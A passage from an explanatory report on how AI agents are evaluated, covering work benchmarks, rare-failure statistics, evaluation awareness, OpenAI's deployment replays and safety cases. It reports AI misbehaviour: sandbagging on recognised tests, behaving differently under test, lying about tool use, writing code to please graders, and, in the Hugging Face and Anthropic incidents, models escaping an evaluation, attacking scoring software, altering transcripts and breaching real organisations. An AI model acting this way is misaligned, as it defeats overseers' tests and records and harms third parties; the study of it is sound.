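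The evaluators also have to imagine being the "reasonable client", because they don't need the earbuds animation and haven't paid for it. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval's experts, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each approved 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

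### Length, file formats and software

Length alone is a weak explanation for the lower scores on the freelance projects, which took people about four times as long as the office tasks. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse as tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer. Agents still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, while they can finish some work in minutes that would take a person hours.

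File formats probably matter more. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index look at or listen to the results in a web viewer, so the benchmark excludes work that is hard to judge this way, including back-end development (the programming behind a website or app). This removed a kind of work that agents are relatively good at and left many projects involving video, 3D models and design. In the first round of tests, 45.6% of the agents' results were poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% contained corrupted files. Agents sometimes delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Their successes were mostly in audio editing, image creation, report writing and interactive charts.

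Formatting errors also lower models' scores on GDPval. Over half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares until Patwardhan and colleagues told it to convert its files to images and inspect them. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. A user could have gotten the same improvement from the same model by asking it to check its pages.

The first scores on the Remote Labor Index also suffered from a weak set-up. Brand and Burnham report that agents had one hour per project and little of the necessary software. The computer-use set-up ran on Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so agents had to use less capable alternatives. The team later installed more software and extended the time limit considerably, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%.

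### Scores later in 2026

Less than eight months after the index's launch, the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models: 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (38 of the 240 projects), 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 (20) and 6.3% for GPT-5.5 (15). Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and, if needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. The increase from 2.5% therefore reflects both better models and a better set-up, but the results don't show how much each contributed.

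Fable 5's 95% confidence interval over 240 projects runs from about 12% to 21%, so its lead over the earlier models is clear. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differ by only five projects, which could easily be chance. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, because evaluators had judged only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model.

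Even Fable 5's better results could fail on closer inspection. Its engagement ring design was much more convincing than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work and discovered the problem when the builder opened the 3D model.

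The 74% on GDPval from February is GPT-5.2 Pro's score, combining wins in 60% of its comparisons and ties in 14%. A newer model doesn't necessarily do better. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on its own version of the benchmark, and Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo ratings are based on pairwise comparisons, and a 45-point deficit means winning about 44% of comparisons against the higher-rated model. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have stopped checking its work too early. On another test of business workflows, Astra did better than Sol.

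These ratings can't be compared with the 74%. In the first version of this adaptation, as Brand and Burnham described it in February, a language model judged the work and compared each model's output only with other models' output. Such a test can rank models but can't show whether any model matches a professional.

### What a score means in hours saved

A professional who uses a model's work has to check it first. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time when the professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

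T = M + R + (1 − w)H.

M is the model's working time, R the time for review, H the time the professional needs without AI, and w the model's win rate. On the 220 public tasks, H averages 404 minutes and R 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so

T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

GPT-5 produced a result 90 times as fast as a professional, but the whole job, including review, went only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, professionals would have been slower than without AI. Under the formula, a model as fast as GPT-5 would need to win about 28% of comparisons to break even. If it won all of them, the work would go about 3.6 times as fast, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reviewing the result.

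The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because a professional would correct an acceptable but imperfect draft instead of starting again. But it also leaves out the harm from mistakes that reviewers miss. Experts called about 3% of GPT-5's losing results catastrophic, for example because they insulted a customer or recommended fraud. That is at most about 2% of all its results, but a single one could do enough harm to outweigh all the time saved.

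### Replaying conversations with a simulated developer

Both benchmarks leave out the exchange in which a client or colleague corrects the work. *SWE-Together*, a benchmark from Meta (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), restores part of that exchange for coding. It has 109 tasks built from 11,260 recorded sessions, about half of them from SWE-chat. The agent gets the project as it was at the time of the original session, along with the developer's first request, which often lacks details the developer gave later.

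A simulated user then takes the developer's place. This language model has an analysis of what the developer wanted and when they stepped in. After each of the agent's turns, it either sends a message or stays silent. Another model judges the finished code against a fixed list of goals with different weights, and a run counts as solved if it earns at least 85% of the marks. Wu and colleagues also measure how much the user had to intervene:

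user correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges.

A correction says something is wrong, while a nudge only expresses doubt. New requests and genuine questions don't count. Two corrections and three nudges give a score of 2.6.

| Model | Solved, single run | Solved in both of two runs | User correction | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 | 10.7 |
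| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 | 21.0 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 | 36.2 |

Across seven models, success and user correction correlated at −0.92. Wu and colleagues plausibly conclude that stronger agents need less help, but the test design produces part of the correlation, because the simulated user complains when the work is wrong or incomplete. User correction also omits the time a developer spends waiting or reading. Opus 4.8 needed slightly less correction than GPT-5.5 but took more than twice as long.

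The code from the developers' original sessions passed on 78% of the 93 tasks with a usable reference solution. About 35% of the goals it missed required something a code change can't contain, such as an explanation to the user. The 63% for Opus 4.8 therefore understates how close its code came to the code from those sessions.

Four people tried to tell the simulated developers from real ones and mistook the simulated one for the real one in 46% of 312 comparisons, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the simulated developers conveyed only 71% to 74% of what the original developers had asked for, so an agent may have lost marks for requirements it was never given.

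### When the new agent takes a different path

If the original agent saved a change to the project too early and the developer objected, that objection doesn't apply to a new agent that waits for permission. The new agent may also make a different mistake, to which the recording contains no reply. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) found that SWE-Together's simulated user often had no suitable reply in such cases. In 96.1% of replays, the simulated user let the agent continue at least once where the real developer had stepped in.

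SWE-WhatIf replaces the sequence of recorded messages with a model of the developer's intents. Each intent has criteria for success and sometimes a condition that must be met before the simulator mentions it. For example, a developer might want the agent to fix a bug without skipping the failing test, and ask for a new test only once the fix works. After each turn, the simulator checks what the agent has done, updates the list of intents and writes the next message in the developer's style.

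To test this, Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with two versions of an agent. One repeated the actions that had annoyed the original developer, and the other avoided them. The careful agent should get better results with less intervention. It won 66.3% of the comparisons with SWE-WhatIf's simulated user and 55.6% with SWE-Together's, though the second result could be chance. But in 52.2% of its replays, SWE-WhatIf's simulated user asked for work that the real developer had never requested.

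Kim and colleagues combine success and effort in one score:

score = share of goals met × (real messages + 1) / (simulated messages + 1).

The message counts exclude the opening request. If the agent meets 80% of the goals after three messages and the real developer sent five, the score is 0.8 × 6/4 = 1.2, or 120%. A complete solution after five messages scores 100%. Whether the faster, less complete result is better depends on what is in the missing 20%, but the formula treats any missing 20% the same.

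Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first of five models across 58 tasks, but the order changed with whether a task included requests triggered by an event, such as a failed test. GPT-6 Sol ranked first on the 35 tasks without such requests and fourth on the 23 with them. Each model attempted each task only once, so some of this change may be luck. Still, a single ranking could mislead a developer whose requests tend to emerge during the work.

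Kim and colleagues also note that SWE-WhatIf's ranking of models is closer than SWE-Together's to the ranking from Agent Arena, which is based on real users' sessions. The comparison covers only five models, which make ten pairs. SWE-WhatIf's ranking differs from Agent Arena's on one pair and SWE-Together's differs on two, so this is weak evidence that the newer simulator is more realistic.

### Judges who know what the work was for

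In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions connected with NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors, who had done the work themselves, judged the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

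Because the questions were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The authors could also judge whether the result was useful research, which can't be determined by testing whether the code runs. But two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and authors may favour the approach they took themselves.

Epoch AI tested agents on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by its own standards. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. An agent could meet that share of the requirements on every task without producing a single result that Epoch would publish.

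### What these tests restore and leave out

| Evaluation | What comes from real work | What remains artificial |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks modelled on professionals' work, judged by others in the occupation | Complete instructions, and judges who don't need the result |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly real briefs, files and finished projects | An imaginary client who never answers |
| SWE-Together and SWE-WhatIf | Developers' requests and reactions | A simulated developer and a language model as judge |
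| Kirgis and colleagues' study | Unpublished questions and the authors' own standards | No decision depends on the result |

GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. In an office, an employee could find that context by asking a colleague or looking through old files. APEX-Agents, another benchmark that Brand and Burnham examined, makes the search more realistic by hiding the relevant documents among files from unrelated projects. Its best score in February was 30%, on banking, consulting and law tasks that took experts about two hours. These tasks differ too much from GDPval's to attribute the lower score to the unrelated files.

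None of these tests lets an agent change a company's live systems, and nobody loses money if the work is wrong. The tests also end once the judge reaches a verdict. A freelancer's client might ask for one correction and then accept the work, and in that case the Remote Labor Index would be too strict. A client might also accept a 3D model and learn a month later that a factory can't produce it, but the index would have counted the model as a success.

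To make SWE-Together repeatable, Wu and colleagues rejected sessions whose main purpose was to deploy software, or that depended on private credentials or the state of a live service. These sessions included some of the riskiest work, and PocketOS lost its database under the same kind of conditions. The final tasks make up less than 1% of the recorded sessions, although the team also excluded many for more ordinary reasons, such as too little conversation or no code changes. A high score on the remaining tasks is weak evidence that an agent is safe to use on a production server.

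### The cost of human judgement

GDPval's main results used three attempts per task and three judges per attempt. For 220 tasks, that makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about 2,000 hours of expert time at an hour each. The Remote Labor Index needs only about 140 hours for 240 projects with three evaluators, because each review is much shorter. Shorter reviews make new models cheaper to test but increase the risk that evaluators miss a fault a paying client would find.

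Automatic judges can't yet replace human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built one that opens the files in real applications, and calibrated it so that its average matched human verdicts on four earlier models. On newer models, its scores were far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models almost correctly, so an automatic judge can help developers compare versions. But an employer who took its percentages literally would expect two to three times as much usable work as human evaluators found.

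The Remote Labor Index team keeps 230 of its 240 projects private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether a brief was unclear or an evaluator unfair. OpenAI found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified by having engineers examine individual tasks. Outsiders can do the same with GDPval's 220 public tasks, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of them had become outdated. One task is to write a forecast-style analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened. Developers can also tune their models to public tasks.

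Developers who replay their own sessions can inspect everything without publishing it. Kim and colleagues had 16 users of coding agents read short replays of their own work with three different agents. Afterwards, 14 changed their ranking of the agents and 10 changed their first choice. The most common lesson, drawn by 12 participants, was that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough. The simulated users were only partly convincing, since participants fully recognised themselves in 49% of the messages. Each replay lasted at most three turns, too short to show what would happen over a long session.

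## What tests before release can say about risk after release

Before releasing an agent, a developer has to judge from a limited number of tests how often the agent will do harm in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while language models in use answer billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in testing can therefore still happen every day after release.

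### From a test result to a release decision

Suppose a company tests a billing agent on 1,000 tasks, sees no wrongful refunds and decides to let it work on real invoices. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives three conditions that must hold to infer from the test that the agent is safe to deploy. The test must include enough tasks to detect the failure, the tasks must resemble those in deployment, and good behaviour must extend beyond the tasks tested. The cases in earlier sections suggest two more. The company has to deploy the same system it tested, including the harness, and the agent has to behave the same way when nobody is testing it.

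A wrong score doesn't always make a release riskier. Some developers test models for dangerous skills such as hacking, and add safeguards if the score passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model can really solve 45% of the tasks. If leaked answers add ten points to its score, the developer adds unnecessary safeguards. If another model can solve 55% but a poor harness lowers its score by ten points, the developer releases it without the safeguards it needs. Errors of that size are realistic, since the choice of harness changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by at least 36 points. Kaur also cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise, which would make them look less dangerous.

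An inflated score makes developers more cautious only if they treat a high score as a warning. When a developer cites a coding benchmark as evidence that an agent can work unsupervised, leaked answers inflate the score and make the release look safer than it is.

Readers of published results often can't tell how hard the testers tried to get a model's best performance. Angulo and colleagues reviewed model documentation and evaluation papers and found that only 13% reported the amount of effort, although the two people who coded the documents often disagreed.

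### No failures in 1,000 runs

If an agent fails on a share p of tasks and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − p)^n.

If an agent has about a 0.3% chance of failing on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs is 5%. A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At 100,000 tasks a day, the test can't rule out up to 300 failures a day, though the true number may be zero.

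If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, so developers can calculate how many runs a test needs. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, uses this rule to show that it needs a few hundred runs without damage to claim a damage rate below 1%. To show that an agent with 100,000 tasks a day fails at most once a day on average, a developer would need 300,000 runs without a failure.

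A small test can easily miss rare failures. The study of 20,574 real coding sessions found 11 episodes with damage that was hard to reverse, or about one in 1,900 sessions. At that rate, a test of 1,000 sessions would contain no such episode 59% of the time, while a deployment with 100,000 sessions a day would have about 53 episodes a day.

Kaur asks how far a clean result should change a developer's mind. Suppose the harm rate is either p₁, which would be too high, or p₀, which would be acceptable. A test with n prompts and no harmful answers multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

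Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n.

When a harm is rarer, finding no cases of it in a test of the same size is weaker evidence about its rate. Suppose a developer thinks rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, then runs 520 prompts and sees no harm. Λ, the probability of that result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate, is about 0.07, so the developer would now give the higher rate a 7% chance. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the chance of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%.

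Kaur also argues that when harm is common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results can favour a lower rate of harm. If the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, a model with the higher rate would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so seeing one or none favours the lower rate.

All these calculations count failures without asking how bad they are. Rabanser and colleagues include severity in their safety score:

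safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of the violations).

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one has a severity of 1, so an agent that commits minor violations on 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits serious violations on 1%. A company might much prefer the first agent, especially if a serious violation can mean losing its customer database.

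Other industries set separate targets for the worst failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation authority's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule above, confirming this through flights alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying nonstop. Aviation and nuclear engineers therefore also model in detail how a system could fail. That is harder for a language model, which has no list of components with known ways of failing.

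### Estimating failures that are too rare to see

Developers can learn more from the same test by asking each question many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%.

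The team used a language model to judge which answers were harmful, and those large percentages are reliable only if that judge was very accurate. If it wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of requests at least once even if the tested model never gave a harmful answer.

Because 10,000 answers per request are expensive, Angell and colleagues also alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. This technique is called importance sampling. If h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the estimated risk is the average of

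h × (probability of this answer from the original model / its probability from the altered model).

If the altered model gives a harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, that answer counts as one hundredth of a harmful answer. This let the team estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method needs access to the model's inner workings, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models. The team also found that harmless rewording can change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a low risk for one wording doesn't guarantee a low risk for another.

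Jones and colleagues use the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast how risky the worst queries will be in a larger deployment. They measure how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, then extend the trend among the ten highest values. If the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes it will shrink by the same fraction with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A behaviour nobody saw in testing could therefore become easy to trigger in deployment for anyone who finds the right query.

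When Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the measured value. The average error corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. About a third were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source.

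These methods estimate the risk of a failure that somebody has already thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next task will bring a new kind of failure. It builds on a classic estimate by the statistician I. J. Good, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 1.2%.

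A developer will want to check this estimate repeatedly and stop testing once it looks low enough. With an ordinary 95% limit, each check adds another chance of error, so the chance of stopping too early can rise well above 5%. Li and colleagues calculate a limit that stays valid however often the developer checks. In their experiments on recorded coding sessions from SWE-chat, this limit was even tighter than the ordinary one.

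The result depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. A developer who classifies every deletion as "data loss" will stop finding new kinds sooner than one who distinguishes a lost draft from a lost database. The method also gives a probability but doesn't predict how severe the next new kind of failure will be. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops related limits for agents with dangerous capabilities, warns that people may treat these limits as unconditional safety claims. The limits hold only under assumptions that the tests don't check.

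### Models that recognise tests

Using tests before release to predict risk after release assumes, among other things, that an agent behaves the same in a test as in deployment. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts that measured the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best of nine leading models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

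A model can recognise that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises one study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how they complied with requests, and another that found little effect when models said they were in a test. But OpenAI writes in its alignment research blog that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The studies cover different models and behaviours, so a small average effect doesn't rule out a large one in a particular test.

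*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model for misalignment because the model mentioned too often that it was in a test. Extra test runs would not have helped, because the model might have behaved differently in any of them than it would in deployment.

Developers often look for statements such as "this is probably a test" in a model's written reasoning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam made such statements in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar, except in one test that included attempts to bypass its safeguards. The report adds that the absence of such statements doesn't prove a model is unaware that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* supports this caution, since its researchers could use the internal activity of all six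 models they examined to distinguish test prompts from real ones.

### OpenAI's evaluations from real traffic

In December 2025, OpenAI described evaluations built from real conversations with its models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave a larger account in June 2026, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take old conversations, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have a model that OpenAI hasn't released yet write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. After release, the team repeats the check on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates of misbehaviour before and after.

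The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with account details and identifying information removed. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business customers, API traffic, and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts don't cover some of the settings where an agent could do the most damage.

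These evaluations measure something different from OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unacceptable answers to 5.7% of the difficult prompts about hate, but hateful content appeared in 0.039% of its replies in real use. OpenAI warns in the model's system card, the safety document published with it, that error rates on the difficult prompts don't represent average traffic. A test like this can show whether safeguards work on difficult prompts, but its failure rate doesn't predict how often the model will fail after release.

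The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

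OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of how often three models would show certain behaviors after release. The median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5. But the forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors, including this one, seem to come from differences between the replay software and the real product. Even when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates didn't match those in use.

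OpenAI's article emphasises categories whose rate changed by at least half between models. For these, the replays predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparisons, and the difficult prompts in seven. But a developer can't know before release which categories these will be. Over all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the replays were no better on average than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one.

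Williams and colleagues also registered only their first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, despite what the titles suggest. They then improved their software and registered a second set after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected errors in the comparison figures. In the first set, the advantage over the difficult prompts could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). In the corrected analysis, the p-value was 0.047, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The team discloses all of this and doesn't treat the final result as confirming its hypothesis.

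Replays seem to solve much of the problem of models recognizing tests. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from every ordinary test. In runs on SWE-bench, the model never mentioned a test of its alignment, but its reasoning referred to how others would check or grade its work in 29% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. A coding agent that thinks about its grader may write code to satisfy the grader, which could be one reason some code passes tests but doesn't satisfy a maintainer.

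Tests before release still can't reliably detect rare failures. OpenAI says that its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes even more data than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues calculated that, with about 700,000 replies, their search could reliably find only kinds that occur in at least 0.003% of replies, which is three a day for a system that sends 100,000 replies a day. The rule of three gives a limit about seven times lower, but it assumes that somebody would recognise a single case, while their calculation requires ten cases.

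### Replaying agents without touching real systems

An agent's next step often depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased agent act on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They worked with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex.

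At first, a model that compared real and imitated sessions picked the imitation as the real one in 11.6% of cases. The team then gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. This raised the share to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This shows that the sessions look realistic to one judge, but it is weaker evidence that the method can forecast an agent's failures. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were roughly right, but the paper doesn't compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with that model's behaviour after release. The original session also helps less when the new agent takes a different path, the same problem that SWE-Together had with its simulated developers. If the new agent deleted things its predecessor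 never touched, the imitating model would have to invent the consequences.

### Tests that missed, caused and caught a risk

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Existing tests did not check for it, but OpenAI's replays would have revealed it before release if the team had run them then. This is encouraging for the method, though the evidence covers only one fairly common behaviour, which Williams and colleagues looked for after they knew it existed.

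In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, the test itself caused the harm when OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation. Angulo and colleagues note that the testers had deliberately relaxed the safeguards to see the models' full ability. Relaxing safeguards is a good way to measure ability, but it also makes a test more dangerous if its containment fails.

The incident doesn't show how often a released agent would do something similar, because released products have safeguards that this test lacked and one event isn't enough to estimate a failure rate. Angulo and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion that isolation can fail to contain a capable system. They also report that the agents' transcripts had been altered, so evaluators can't rely on an agent's own records to show that it stayed within bounds. The purpose of the attack is also in dispute. OpenAI first said that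 the models had reached an answer key, while an independent investigation concluded that they were targeting the software that scored them.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) also cites reports from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in its account of agents that affected real systems during cyber evaluations. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Pan, Hong and Xie attribute such incidents to failed supervision of the test environment as well as model error. A developer who fixes only the model would leave the next test exposed to the same danger.

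In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. It is hard to check whether such a decision was right, because developers can compare their forecasts with real use only after a release. Published comparisons will therefore tend to leave out the models that worried developers most.

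### Release in stages

A developer can also start with a few users and expand only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the billing agent handles 1,000 real tasks a day for a month. If it makes no wrongful refunds in these 30,000 tasks, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate falls to 0.01%, or ten wrongful refunds a day at 100,000 daily tasks. If the true failure rate is 0.3%, the limited release affects about three customers on the first day, instead of the 300 that a full release would affect.

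A staged release tests the agent on real tasks, so the developer doesn't have to guess what users will ask. But the first users may be unusually skilled or careful, and Jones and colleagues point out that a trial with early users can't account for changes in use over time. A staged release also works better for frequent, repairable mistakes than for rare disasters. If an agent is expected to delete one database a year, a month without a deletion is weak evidence that it is safe, and the first deletion may happen to a customer in the trial.

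### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can detect failures that tests missed. A list of incidents can reveal their causes, but developers also need to know how much work the agent did to calculate how often it fails. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend counting tasks, hours or tool calls for this purpose. Ten wrongful refunds in a week may be alarming if the agent handled 1,000 tasks, but an improvement if it handled a million.

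They also argue that evidence goes out of date when the model, its data or its tools change. Changes to the harness can have the same effect, as happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. Repeating every test after each change would be expensive, so a developer has to decide which changes could affect which results. A developer can misjudge a change, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort.

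For irreversible actions such as the deletion at PocketOS, monitoring may come too late, so these need technical limits or delays as well.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can check a developer's claims, but they usually can't see private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested how much this matters by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the judge also couldn't see the model's reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference may be due to chance.

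Outsiders can therefore learn something useful about chat models from public data. No such comparison exists for agents, and replaying their work requires the code and tool responses from the original sessions. This is a good reason to place outside evaluators inside a company, where they could use the private data and check whether the tested system matches the released one. They would still depend on the company for access, and if they couldn't publish their evidence, the public would have to trust the evaluators instead of the developer.

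Access also doesn't fix every problem with a test. The evaluator that declined to assess a model had found that its tests were too easy for the model to recognise as tests. Declining was probably more useful than giving a favourable verdict, but the developer then had to decide on the release without the evaluator's assessment.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For the billing agent, the steps might be that the agent can issue refunds of up to $100, that the payment system blocks larger refunds, and that the agent issued wrongful refunds in fewer than 0.01% of trial tasks. A reader can challenge any step, for instance by asking whether the trial included customers with yearly contracts.

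This argument depends heavily on the refund limit. If at most 0.01% of tasks end in a wrongful refund and the agent handles 100,000 tasks a day, the company would lose no more than $1,000 a day to wrongful refunds, provided the limit holds and the agent makes only one refund per task. Without the limit, tests could have shown that large refunds were rare, but not how large a single refund could be.

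Safety cases can also make weak evidence look strong by combining tests that share a flaw. For example, five test suites can seem more convincing than one even if the agent behaves well in all five because it recognises them as tests. Kaur argues mathematically that if everything the tests observe passes through one strategy that the model adopts when it suspects a test, combining more tests can't reveal more about the model than that strategy does. A safety case would need some evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour in tests, such as a technical limit on its permissions or records from real use.
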